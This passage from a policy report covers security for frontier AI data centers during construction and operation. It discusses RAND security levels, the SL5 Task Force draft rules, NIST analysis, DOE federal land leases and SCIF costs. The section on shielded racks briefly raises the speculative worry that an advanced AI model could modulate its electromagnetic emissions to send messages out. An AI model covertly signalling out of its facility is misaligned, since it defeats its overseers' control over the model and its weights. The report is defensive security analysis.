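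RAND's catalog of attacks bears more directly on construction. It lists the electric wiring in the walls among the equipment an attacker might tamper with. It also describes how thieves took the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, the US retailer, after getting into its network through the heating and ventilation system. According to a press account that RAND cites, the attackers in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get a single mechanic into the plant at Natanz. A state could go to similar lengths to get an electrician into a data center in Texas.

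The experts whom RAND consulted argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce a company's productivity. They agreed more easily on which measures belonged on the list than on which mattered most, so a developer with a limited budget can't tell from the list whether to spend its next million dollars on guards or shielding. RAND does warn that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. It describes the levels as a rough tool and doesn't name a certifier. RAND also thought that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

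RAND's later, more practical *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, tells companies with their own computing sites to use badges, biometric checks, guards and cameras. They should keep footage and entry logs for 90 days, and track old hardware until they destroy it. The page covers the "design" phase of the AI system, not of the building. The closest it comes to a construction rule is advice to train contractors on site security policies.

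Keeping footage for 90 days suits a working data hall, where the owner wants to know who came in last month, but it would be far too short for a building site. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months from land clearing to full operation, so a developer who followed the 90-day rule there would have deleted the footage of the concrete crews long before the chips arrived.

SL3 now appears to have a more formal standard. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" at a NIST workshop on July 22, 2026, according to NIST (2026). An SL3 standard would be a sensible place to set rules for screening tradespeople, because it would matter to more companies than an SL5 standard and the attackers at SL3 include insiders and industrial spies. The agenda gives only the talk's title, so it is unclear whether RAND's standard includes such rules.

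### What the SL5 draft asks of the building

The SL5 Task Force brings together people from AI labs, data center operators, chip suppliers and government. In its draft, the task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, and notes that a mention isn't an endorsement. The list, which was still growing, named nobody from xAI, Oracle or Crusoe, so the labs were better represented than the companies that build the data centers.

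Thiergart and colleagues wrote most of the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's text unchanged and adds stricter settings and guidance, so companies that already use the catalog can adopt it more easily. SP 800-53 has no direct equivalent for facility construction, so the Task Force covered it in a separate chapter that draws on ICD 705.

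The chapter applies to Red Zones, where the company may process or store protected information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. Every opening for air, power or fire suppression must preserve the barrier. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person following the first. Nothing inside may be wireless. The power supply needs its own conditioning, because someone measuring the current outside could otherwise learn about the work inside.

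The table compares the draft with the rules for a SCIF inside the United States.

| | SCIF under ICD 705 | Red Zone under the SL5 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RF shielding | When the TEMPEST authority directs it | Required |
| Sound insulation | Much of it unnecessary where nobody discusses secrets | Required |
| Alarm response | 5 minutes for open storage, 15 for closed storage | The same |
| Entering without an escort | Government clearance | The company's own highest vetting tier |
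| Building crew | US companies, with US citizens preferred | No separate rule; depends on which parts of ICD 705 the company adopts |
| Final approval | Government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

The draft's shielding and soundproofing requirements are stricter than the government's. The stricter shielding is easy to defend because the expected attacker is a top intelligence service. Soundproofing server halls to prevent eavesdropping is harder to justify because the fans are already loud, and a company could reasonably ask to apply that rule only to offices.

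The draft requires every place from which staff reach the protected network to lie inside a Red Zone, and it gives San Francisco as an example of a remote office. A lab with a fully compliant campus in Texas would still have to build SCIF-like rooms wherever its researchers work, quite possibly in a leased tower with other tenants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied research know-how, expect that some measures to protect it would need government support and years of preparation.

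The Task Force does not publish a fixed list of the ICD 705 provisions that apply, because the choice depends on which threats a company fears, so two companies could both claim to have built to the draft and have quite different buildings. Thiergart and colleagues think that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with extra overlays for AI data centers and for the secure offices of AI companies.

### Shielded racks

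Inside the Red Zones, the systems in the Weight Enclaves need a second layer of shielding at the level of the rack. The draft calls for 100 decibels of shielding from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, a figure taken from the NSA's specification for shielded enclosures. That would cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, a million times more than the 40 decibels that DAVIS Construction gives for SCIF walls. Any air that cools the rack would have to pass through a shielded vent. If the vent were made of metal tubes 1 centimeter wide, it would need to be about 5 centimeters deep to weaken a 10-gigahertz signal by 100 decibels.

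Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding the racks as well as the room. Shielded racks still protect the weights if the outer shield fails, and they separate one part of a facility from another. A more speculative worry is that an advanced AI model might learn to vary its own electromagnetic emissions to send messages out.

The draft's "Weight Enclave" includes training, fine-tuning and running protected models, along with research that requires looking directly at the weights. On a campus built to train one frontier model, most of the accelerators would be in the enclave, so most of them would need shielded racks.

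Each enclave must also stay within a single facility. Its outgoing connection is kept narrow, and staff have to carry larger data transfers on encrypted drives. This makes it hard for a thief to send out terabytes of weights, but it may also make it impossible to train one model across several campuses, which the Task Force lists as an open question.

It also leaves open several questions that matter to anyone drawing plans now: whether racks need the full 100 decibels or a reduced figure, how to classify Red Zones for TEMPEST purposes, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer can choose racks at the end of the project, but a requirement for a separate building would change the site plan.

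### Vetting, escorts and two-person teams

The draft calls its five tiers of private vetting "sensitivity levels". Everyone fills in a disclosure packet modeled on the SF-86, the US security clearance application form, and the company checks it against the private sources the law allows. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. People at the highest level also accept restrictions after they leave.

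The weak point of this vetting is that the company can't search CIA records, as the government does for foreign workers on SCIF projects abroad. State law may also limit how closely the company can monitor staff in California and Illinois, and the Task Force has not worked out equivalent checks for people who aren't US citizens. The background-check packets would also be valuable to a spy, because a lab's collection would list exactly the people with access to its weights. RAND notes that a hacking group based in China used a password stolen from a government subcontractor to obtain SF-86 records affecting tens of millions of people.

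Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, needs a continuous escort, and someone must log what they do. These rules are meant to prevent a single bribed or blackmailed employee from acting alone. A separate rule requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the model weights, so a thief who got past the access rules would still need an accomplice to approve the operation.

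A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people on duty around the clock takes a little over eight people working 40 hours each. Keeping a pair in every hall of a campus with eight buildings of four halls would take about 270 people at the top vetting level, not counting leave, sickness or escorts. An operator would probably leave most halls unoccupied most of the time or treat several halls as one zone, and either choice affects where the architect puts the doors.

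The draft has much less on the people who build the zone. An outside electrician needs an escort once a hall is live, but not while wiring the empty hall, because it doesn't yet contain protected information. Construction is also the best time to hide something in the wall. ICD 705 deals with this through the construction security plan. A company that included the plan in its chosen subset would be covered, but the draft's facility chapter doesn't explicitly require companies to include it. The draft's supply chain rules require main contractors to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. Those rules mainly concern hardware, but a developer could apply the same clause to the building trades, which would mean about 90 firms at a site like Abilene.

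### AI705, and switching on within six months

The Task Force has started on one of the overlays its draft called for. Luis Cosio, a member of its staff, presented "AI705" at the July workshop, in a session on construction, operational technology and physical security. The title describes an overlay on ICD 705 for work areas that can withstand nation-states and for protection against emanations in frontier AI data centers. Judging only by its title, the overlay appears to cover researchers' offices and the unsettled TEMPEST questions, and it may replace each company's own choice of provisions with a common set. The title doesn't mention building crews or the sabotage of cooling and power, though the overlay itself may go further.

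The Task Force wants a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to have SL5 working within six months of deciding to adopt it, and doesn't expect labs to follow all these rules today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the period as three to six months. The Task Force has in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, when the models would be worth far more to a thief and the usual openness would be harder to justify.

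In six months, a company that has already vetted enough people can disconnect a network, tighten the entry rules and begin escorting visitors, but it can't put a continuous shield around a working hall. The six-month aim therefore only makes sense for a building that already meets the physical requirements and has been running under looser rules.

Records also have to be made during construction, when they cost very little, because no later spending can recreate them. If nobody kept a list of workers or photographed the walls before the drywall went up, the security chief will have little evidence to use when certifying the building.

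### Can a company certify its own building?

Under ICD 705, different people do the inspections and give the final approval. The SL5 draft would let a company make its site security manager the accreditor, so one person could write the construction security plan, check the walls and approve the result.

The company also sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, and it picks the threats that determine which parts of ICD 705 apply. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but they leave the question unanswered.

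There is a reasonable case for letting a company's security chief approve its facility. For a company without a government sponsor, the alternative is no formal approval, and contractors who do have sponsors complain of long waits. An outside official probably would not know better, since nobody appears to have accredited a gigawatt-scale AI campus before. The security chief can see every drawing and every contractor, and is protecting the company's own property. The government already trusts some contractors to approve their own open storage areas, although those contractors follow an agency's procedures and answer to that agency.

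The case against draws on experience in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government and industry. It concludes that a working regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and more gaps appeared. The SL5 draft has requirements, but its verification is in-house and it has no enforcement. A security chief who refuses to approve a hall leaves a very expensive building idle, and the chief executive may overrule that decision.

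Mistaken certifications are harder to catch in construction. A later test may show that a company wrongly certified its network, but the evidence of a badly built wall is hidden behind plaster, and an outsider who arrives two years later can only read the file.

Self-certification also gives weak assurance to the outsiders who most need it. IAPS argues that a standard would let companies show their security credibly to investors, insurers and customers. But if xAI self-certified Colossus, Anthropic, a tenant there, would depend on the word of its rival's security chief.

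Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes, each with an outside check. The strictest is a new law requiring developers of high-risk models to submit a security plan to a government institute, which would review it, inspect the site and run its own break-in tests. Developers who failed would face penalties. Under the second, the federal government would buy only from developers that an outside assessor had examined. Under the mildest, an industry body would send third-party auditors and publish a register of certified firms. Mitch and colleagues rate the security benefit of the law as high and that of the industry body as medium-low, because the body may soften its standards to attract members. They add that developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. These ratings are judgments from a handful of cases.

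All three regimes start with the developer or its model. That is late for buildings, because Crusoe and xAI's contractors begin work long before there is a model to register, and a data center developer like Crusoe may not train models at all. A regime that covers construction would have to start with the site. Until such a regime exists, a company could fix the worst weakness of self-certification without any new law by keeping its own accreditor and paying an independent firm to inspect each wall before the crew closes it.

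### What the government has drafted

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), which announces the July workshop, describes the workshop as part of NIST's effort to write those standards. IAPS had proposed much the same arrangement, with NIST's Computer Security Division leading and other agencies and industry helping. It wanted the standards to start with a baseline of current good practice and add protection against nation-states later.

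The first result was SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published on July 27, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with the high-performance computing systems that scientists use, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide the machines into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management, and describe the threats to them, including those involving the small controllers on server boards that also worried the Harris brothers. The document is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, meant as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST took comments on it until September 25.

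Guo and Tomlinson write that complete security must also consider the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff. Their draft excludes all of this and leaves it to a "correlative initiative", for which they give no name or date where they set out the scope.

For convenience, NIST's analysis of AI data center security uses "AI data center" to mean only the facility's computing environment. A careful reader should understand this, but the shorthand could mislead in a sales brochure. A developer could truthfully claim to follow the analysis without changing how it builds.

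Some work on the missing part seems to be under way. Tomlinson belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies, and he gave a talk at the workshop entitled "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". He also chaired the session on construction, where speakers from the company SMET.ai discussed the defense of computing, mechanical and electrical systems and the gaps between older building practice and AI infrastructure. Staff from the Pentagon's high-performance computing program led a discussion group on facilities, whose topics included construction and personnel security. An official from ODNI, which oversees the SCIF rules, opened the event.

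The people who would need to agree on a building standard have begun to meet. The CAISI framework may well be the correlative initiative, or the start of it, though NIST hasn't said so. In July 2026 the framework was still only a talk, and Guo and Tomlinson described a framework for the whole data center as "an ongoing effort". By then, crews had broken ground at all five of the large Stargate campuses that followed Abilene. A government standard finished in 2027 could still affect how those sites choose staff, receive equipment and control entry, but it would come too late to change the spacing of their halls.

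### What the existing standards leave out

Data center owners already have many standards to choose from. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines whether the most common ones suit data centers that train frontier models. It covers several NIST publications (including SP 800-53), the international standard ISO 27001, the SOC 2 audits that many customers ask for, and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. The study found that these standards work well for the ordinary data centers they were written for, but none was written with AI training in mind.

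Most of the gaps in existing standards concern computing. The standards are designed for dangerous traffic that crosses the edge of the network, but in a training cluster most of it moves between chips, too fast for the usual inspection tools. They don't treat checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as a target for theft. Stopping a cluster to investigate a break-in also costs much more than stopping an office server, so operators are reluctant to do it.

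The finding on buildings is that physical attacks and attacks on power and cooling systems matter more when the attacker is a state. Current standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals, except for classified environments. This confirms one reason the SL5 draft turned to ICD 705, which is that commercial standards offered little to copy.

The think tank's own recommendations, however, don't cover construction. It recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls and adding an overlay for AI, as the Task Force did. Its other short-term advice concerns checkpoints, management networks and incident response plans. It also limits its analysis to sites with one owner and one tenant. At Abilene, Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI split those roles, so a standard for that campus would also have to specify who is responsible for the building's construction.

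ETSI, a European standards body, has set requirements for access control, data protection and integrity in AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. ETSI defines a platform as computing resources, storage, networking and software, which doesn't include the hall that houses them. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) covers design, access, operations and resilience, but it is a reference guide that an industry advisory board wrote for security professionals, and developers don't have to follow it.

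### What binds a private builder

A company building a frontier AI data center on its own land for commercial customers doesn't have to follow any of these documents. RAND's levels come from research, the SL5 draft was published for comment, and NIST offers SP 800-239 to private organizations as voluntary guidance. ICD 705 applies only if the company builds a SCIF for a government sponsor.

ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) traces part of the problem to the AI sector's legal status. The government does not formally recognize the sector as critical infrastructure, so it lacks the protection standards, information sharing and mapping of important sites that would suit its role. Recognition would give some agency a reason to write a building code for data halls, though it would not create one by itself.

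Data rules already apply to many of these sites. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's guide to the NIST draft, mentions federal protocols for controlled unclassified information, patient confidentiality law, and privacy law in California and Europe. These rules govern how the information in the machines is handled, so an owner could comply with them without vetting any of the workers who built the site.

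Some people want the government to do much more than set rules. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Nevo helped develop those levels and concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet meet SL5. A national program could pay for security work that companies skip because part of the benefit goes to others. But it would take years, and the current campuses are already being built.

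For now, a private builder's strongest obligations are probably those in its contracts with customers. OpenAI or Anthropic could write parts of the SL5 draft into their next construction deal, along with inspections before the walls are closed and a clause binding every subcontractor to the same duties. Crusoe would then have to comply, whatever NIST decided. A tenant has the most influence before the developer orders the steel, and much less once the building is finished, as it was when Anthropic arrived at Colossus. The federal government can also set such terms when it is the landlord.

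## Security terms for AI data centers on federal land

The Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the US national laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, has been offering private companies long leases on its land for AI data centers and the power plants to run them. As the landlord, DOE can write security requirements into a lease before the developer orders building materials.

How much DOE can ask of developers depends on what the land is worth to them, and several terms of the offer reduce that value. At an industry day for the Idaho site in September 2025, officials said developers could not use DOE's internal power network or its water rights, and DOE would not supply a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Companies also take the land "as is, where is", according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits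 Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, and pay to build, run and eventually dismantle everything on it.

Faster permits may help developers only a little. DOE told Idaho bidders that it would liberally use categorical exclusions, which spare certain types of project a full environmental review. But signing a federal lease triggers federal environmental law, which developers on private land can often avoid. Perkins Coie saw no sign of substantial exemptions in the solicitations and thought that aggressive construction schedules might slip.

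DOE's most valuable offer is probably cheap loans. Its loan office can lend up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible costs for as long as 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The law restricts combining these loans with other federal help, but a project on leased federal land is exempt if the developer pays its rent entirely in cash and at fair market value. So if DOE lowered the rent for a developer who agreed to expensive security, the project might lose its loan.

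### Two executive orders

President Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure, signed on January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Applicants had to describe their security measures, including which people and materials they would let in. Companies that won leases were also expected to help the government assess the national security implications of models trained there.

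These conditions mostly concerned data centers already in operation. The order didn't set rules for construction crews or require wall inspections. But developers would have had to explain their access rules to win a lease, and an agency could have asked about the construction site at the same time.

President Trump's order on data center permits revoked Biden's order in July 2025 and kept none of these conditions. It is mainly about quicker environmental reviews, financial support and opening up federal land. The closest it comes to such a condition is on military land, where the Defense Department must consider security and the protection of its forces when it leases a site. That requirement protects the base but doesn't oblige the tenant to protect its model weights.

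DOE issued its solicitations a few weeks later. By then, no presidential order required it to ask how a tenant would protect a model, so any lease term on this would have to come from DOE itself. The AI Action Plan, published the same week as the July order, had nevertheless called for new security standards.

### From sixteen sites to four

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) began by asking industry for ideas. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), published in April, listed 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos and the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles its nuclear weapons. DOE hoped construction would start by the end of 2025 and the data centers would be running by the end of 2027, about the same schedule as in Biden's order.

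The document listed "secure locations" among the advantages of DOE land. Its questions to industry were mostly about power, water, cooling and community relations. One question, about the challenges of building on DOE sites, mentioned physical security and cybersecurity alongside the timeline. DOE also asked for ideas for new construction methods that would speed up the work, but not how a developer would protect a site during construction.

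In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) chose four sites, and Los Alamos and Pantex were not among them. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), the department called the program a step toward "the next Manhattan Project" and said it was still evaluating other locations.

The table gives the dates and land for each solicitation. Law firms and DOE differ by a few days on some of them.

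| Site | Solicitation issued | Bids due | Land on offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 8, 2025 | November 7, 2025 | Up to 100,000 acres, with 44,000 prioritized for quick development |
| Oak Ridge Reservation, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | About 245 acres in two areas |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | December 5 or 6, 2025 | 250 to 450 acres, chosen from more than 3,100 |
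| Paducah, Kentucky | October 31 or November 4, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About 785 acres |

Space may be the best security feature DOE can offer, because distance can replace some shielding. If Idaho's 44,000 prioritized acres formed a square, a building in the middle would be about four miles from the edge. The larger of the two plots beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory covers 73 acres. If that plot were square, its middle would be less than 900 feet from the edge, and the buildings would cover much of it.

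### What the Oak Ridge lease would require

The Oak Ridge solicitation shows in some detail what DOE expects from its tenants. The table summarizes its terms and how they would apply during construction.

| Subject | What DOE asks for | Effect during construction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign ownership | A bidder organized under US law, with majority US ownership and control | Covers the developer; unclear how far it reaches down to subcontractors |
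| Foreign influence | Disclosure of foreign connections by every project participant, with reviews for the life of the lease | DOE can have a person or company taken off the project |
| Worker citizenship and vetting | No rule in the lease requirements, proposal instructions or possible mandatory clauses | Left to the developer unless DOE adds a rule later |
| Site access | No existing restrictions on the land; the developer builds a fence if DOE thinks it necessary | Gate checks depend on the security plan |
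| Security plan | Required, covering cyber, physical, supply chain and other risks | Could cover construction, though DOE does not say that it must |
| Inspection | DOE can enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency | No fixed points at which work stops for an inspector |

The most developed security terms cover foreign ownership. DOE bars "entities of concern", which include companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The energy secretary can add others that pose an unmanageable threat. A bidder certifies that neither it nor any other participant in the project is an entity of concern. If a participant's foreign ownership changes, the developer has 15 business days to tell DOE. DOE can cancel the lease if a risk can't be reduced enough, and the developer can't appeal the result of the review.

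It is unclear whether a drywall subcontractor counts as a "participant". At Abilene, where the builders used about 90 subcontractors, the answer would determine whether the foreign influence review covered a few firms or nearly everyone with access to the walls.

DOE may also add a clause requiring the developer to give advance notice of certain equipment changes, including those involving drones made in a "country of concern" (a term that covers China), equipment running code written there, or internet-connected equipment from there. The developer would also have to report any entity from such a country that will have physical or remote access to equipment after delivery. This would help with the tampered chillers and leftover maintenance accounts that worry security specialists. The clause does not ban such equipment or access, but DOE can demand changes or end the lease. It applies only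 to changes in the proposed equipment, so DOE would have to catch any problem with the original list in its first review.

DOE devotes one paragraph to the security plan. It expects to refine the plan with the winning bidder and base it on "existing standards", but does not name any. Neither the SL5 draft nor NIST's SP 800-239 was available when DOE wrote this in autumn 2025. DOE has long protected its own laboratories and nuclear material, so its officials would probably start from the rules it uses for those.

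Security also counts for little when DOE chooses the winner. The most important criteria are the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The security plan is one of 17 items in the project plan, along with water efficiency and community impact, and the project plan is one of the two least important criteria. DOE can still reject a bidder whose security risks it considers too great. But a bidder who goes well beyond the minimum gains little, and if the extra cost lowers the rent it can offer, it loses points on the return to the government.

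### The missing rules for the crew

DOE asks bidders for a workforce plan and suggests topics including apprenticeships, childcare and local housing. It also encourages companies to help teach schoolchildren about AI. It does not mention background checks on construction workers. One possible clause would require the developer to report the citizenship of any new board member, but there is no similar rule for these workers.

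The construction plan has the same gap. Its suggested contents include scheduling charts, cost analysis and contingency plans for overruns. An Oak Ridge developer could include the contents of a construction security plan in its general security plan, but DOE does not ask it to.

DOE has kept the power to fill these gaps. The solicitation makes development and construction "subject to DOE security requirements", and DOE reserves the right to impose any requirement it considers necessary or desirable to keep the lease in line with the law and its own policies. DOE could therefore write a lease that requires a list of workers, identity checks at the gate and an inspection before each wall is closed, without a new statute. Bidders might reasonably complain that they could not price such terms in advance.

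Detailed security plans in bids could also be exposed. Proposals are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government documents, so DOE warns bidders to leave out sensitive details unless they are necessary. Bidders can mark confidential passages, but DOE makes the final decision on what to release. A detailed plan would also be a target for theft, and the copy in the government's procurement file would need protection. DOE could ask for a short outline with the bid and request the full plan after selection.

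### Protecting the laboratory or protecting the model

Many of the Oak Ridge terms are meant to protect DOE's own operations. The laboratory next to one of the plots has more than 7,000 staff and hosts Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A tenant must not interfere with DOE's work, connect to its utilities without permission or build structures that harm the site's security. These terms make sense for an agency that may soon have thousands of construction workers next door, but they would not help keep spies out of the data hall.

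The laboratory's security doesn't automatically cover the tenant. The plots beside the laboratory lie outside its fenced area, on both sides of a state highway, so the developer would have to provide its own security in depth.

Part of the second Oak Ridge area is the footprint of K-25, a mile-long uranium enrichment plant from the Manhattan Project. The footprint is now a national historical park, and preservation agreements limit development there. DOE presumes that any new data center would have to convey the scale of the old plant to visitors on a nearby viewing platform, which means building it "to draw attention". A museum next to the land receives visitors every day. A developer could instead use the other 67 acres, which surround much of the footprint, but would still share roads with neighbors.

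Some terms, such as a ban on hostile foreign owners, protect both the laboratory and the tenant's models. DOE must also approve any sublease, which could give it a say over who else moves into the building. That would be useful on a campus where rival companies share space, as Anthropic and xAI do at Colossus. But renting computing time on someone else's chips may not count as a sublease, so the lease would have to define the term clearly. DOE asks bidders who will use the data center, so it would at least know the original customers.

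Once the building is running, DOE's right of entry could conflict with the SL5 draft's escort rule for Red Zones. A developer may not put up a fence that keeps DOE staff out in an emergency, even if they arrive without notice. The developer can comply with both if it has escorts on duty at all hours or agrees with DOE in advance on which DOE staff it will vet.

A campus with its own reactor would have to follow another set of rules. DOE prefers bids that include nuclear or geothermal power, and a reactor needs either a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or authorization from DOE. Both require strict security for the reactor, and some of its guards and fences might also protect the data center. If the campus is badly planned, though, the reactor could be much better protected than the model weights.

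### The other sites and the military

Public summaries of the other three solicitations focus on land, energy and deadlines. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idaho lease, which has a development period of 6 to 18 months, a construction period of one to two years and at least ten years of operation. It mentions secure infrastructure as one of DOE's aims but gives no security terms. The Paducah announcement, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025), invites offers from US companies and lists technology, finances and permits as the criteria for judging them.

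A solicitation may have security rules even if a press release or law firm's summary doesn't mention them, because a single paragraph like the one in the Oak Ridge document is easy to leave out. According to Perkins Coie, DOE used the same three project types at every site and described the purpose of the leases in nearly identical words. The security terms may therefore be similar too. Savannah River is the most likely exception because the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, runs that competition.

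The armed forces are also offering land. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on unused land at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, and the Army has pursued similar deals. The law that governs these leases normally requires a clause letting the government revoke the lease at any time. The head of the service can omit the clause if that would promote national defense or the public interest. Few lenders would finance a multibillion-dollar campus if the government could revoke its lease at any time, so developers will press the service to omit the clause. The service could agree only if the developer accepts security terms for the construction phase.

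Construction crews who have to enter a military base through its main gate would also face the base's identity checks, which is more than the public record shows for Abilene. Crews building on a plot outside the fence would not go through these checks. The checks are meant to keep dangerous people away from troops and weapons. Only the lease can require the tenant to record who ran the cables or to inspect the walls.

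### Who has been chosen

On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) selected Amentum, an engineering contractor with long experience at federal nuclear sites, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. The proposed project includes a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of on-site power generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear energy. Any final lease still depended on negotiations, permits and "safety and security evaluations", which NNSA did not describe.

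A company like Amentum may suit this kind of project better than an ordinary developer because it already works under government security rules. NNSA did not name an AI company as the customer or say which firms would build the data halls.

About seven and a half months passed between the bidding deadline and the selection, nearly twice the 122 days in which xAI says it built Colossus. Amentum still did not have a lease. If the parties had signed a lease on the day of the announcement and met DOE's shortest schedule, six months for development and a year for construction, the data center would have been ready in January 2028. On the longest schedule, it would open in early 2030. DOE's original target was the end of 2027.

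Under DOE's fastest plan for Savannah River, main construction would not have started before January 2027, too late for crews to be putting up data halls by December 2026. Oak Ridge bidders faced a similar limit because DOE does not normally allow construction before it finishes the environmental review.

The slow start has one benefit for security. The lease was still under negotiation when NIST published its threat analysis a week after the selection, and the SL5 draft had by then been public for four months. Unlike the builders of the later Stargate campuses, NNSA and Amentum could read both documents before deciding how far apart to place the halls and what rules to set for the crew.

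### Proposals for a clearer trade

The Institute for Progress has proposed a more deliberate exchange through what it calls special compute zones. The government would use its powers over land, permits and energy to help companies build very large clusters of around five gigawatts, and would expect strong security in return. A zone could offset the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, because the secure company would also get its power connection early.

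DOE's program has the land and some of the finance for such a zone, but it mostly treats security as a condition that bidders must meet. To reward bidders for better security, DOE could give the security plan more weight in the scoring, or offer the best plots and quickest reviews to bidders who accept a stricter standard. Neither change would reduce the rent, so the loan rules would not prevent either one.

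Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, from July 2025, is mainly about building quickly. It estimates that the US AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of new power capacity by 2028, and proposes using federal land and faster permits to help supply it. The Savannah River data center would provide about 2 percent of that. Security rules that apply only on DOE land would therefore miss most of the industry, unless customers and insurers copied them elsewhere.

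Strict terms could also drive companies away. A developer can instead buy land in Texas, where it would not face a federal landlord's questions about its construction workers. Companies that want a reactor, a federal loan or government customers have more reason to stay. Oak Ridge National Laboratory may itself need outside computing capacity from October 2028, although DOE says every project must be viable without the laboratory's business. If the laboratory became a customer, it could set security conditions in its computing contract as well as in the lease.

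DOE officials are unlikely to end the lease on a billion-dollar campus because a contractor skipped a wall inspection. When a lease ends early, the tenant must normally demolish the buildings and restore the land, unless DOE chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them. A lease that relied on this penalty would probably leave small violations unpunished, and hidden construction flaws usually come from small violations. Smaller remedies would be more credible, such as stopping work on one hall until an inspector has seen inside its walls, or making the developer reopen a wall that a crew closed too soon.

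## What classified practices would cost in money and time

When a landlord stops work on a hall until an inspector has looked inside its walls, somebody pays for the inspector, for the idle crew and possibly for a later opening date. No developer has published these costs for an AI campus, but a rough estimate is possible from trade prices and a few assumptions:

Penalty = (secure floor area × extra cost per square foot) + (vetted labor hours × wage premium) + (months of delay × value of a month)

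Secure floor area is the space the developer builds to SCIF-like standards. Vetted labor hours are the hours worked by people whom the developer screens more thoroughly than it otherwise would, and the wage premium is the extra pay needed to hire them. A month of delay counts only if it pushes back the date when the chips start running, so an inspection that crews can work around adds nothing to the last term.

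### What a secure square foot costs

In early 2025, Area Development put the cost of building a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, gives about $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complicated ones. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot.

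These prices are for whole rooms, but the formula needs only the extra cost of making a room secure. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers tried to separate the two in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a bulletin for military budget planners. The planner starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adds percentages for the SCIF's size, the threat, shielding, location and the supply of labor.

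The bulletin estimates costs for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside the United States that needs no RF shielding. Ordinary construction costs $252 per square foot, stronger construction adds $202, and security labor adds another $227. For the same SCIF in a friendly foreign country, stronger construction adds $252 per square foot and security labor adds $530. In *UFC 4-010-05*, the Defense Department also expected the large cost increases to come overseas, mainly from the rules on personnel, companies and site access.

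Bigger rooms cost less per square foot. For a domestic SCIF of more than 50,000 square feet, the Corps' percentages and the same $252 starting price give a construction extra of about $177 per square foot without RF shielding and $353 with it. Those are 2012 prices, and the bulletin expired in 2014, but they suggest that counting the whole trade range of $350 to $1,000 as extra cost is too pessimistic for an office. A data hall might justify some of the difference because it needs far larger power filters and shielded vents. The estimate therefore uses the whole range, which probably overstates the cost of materials.

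### A one-gigawatt campus

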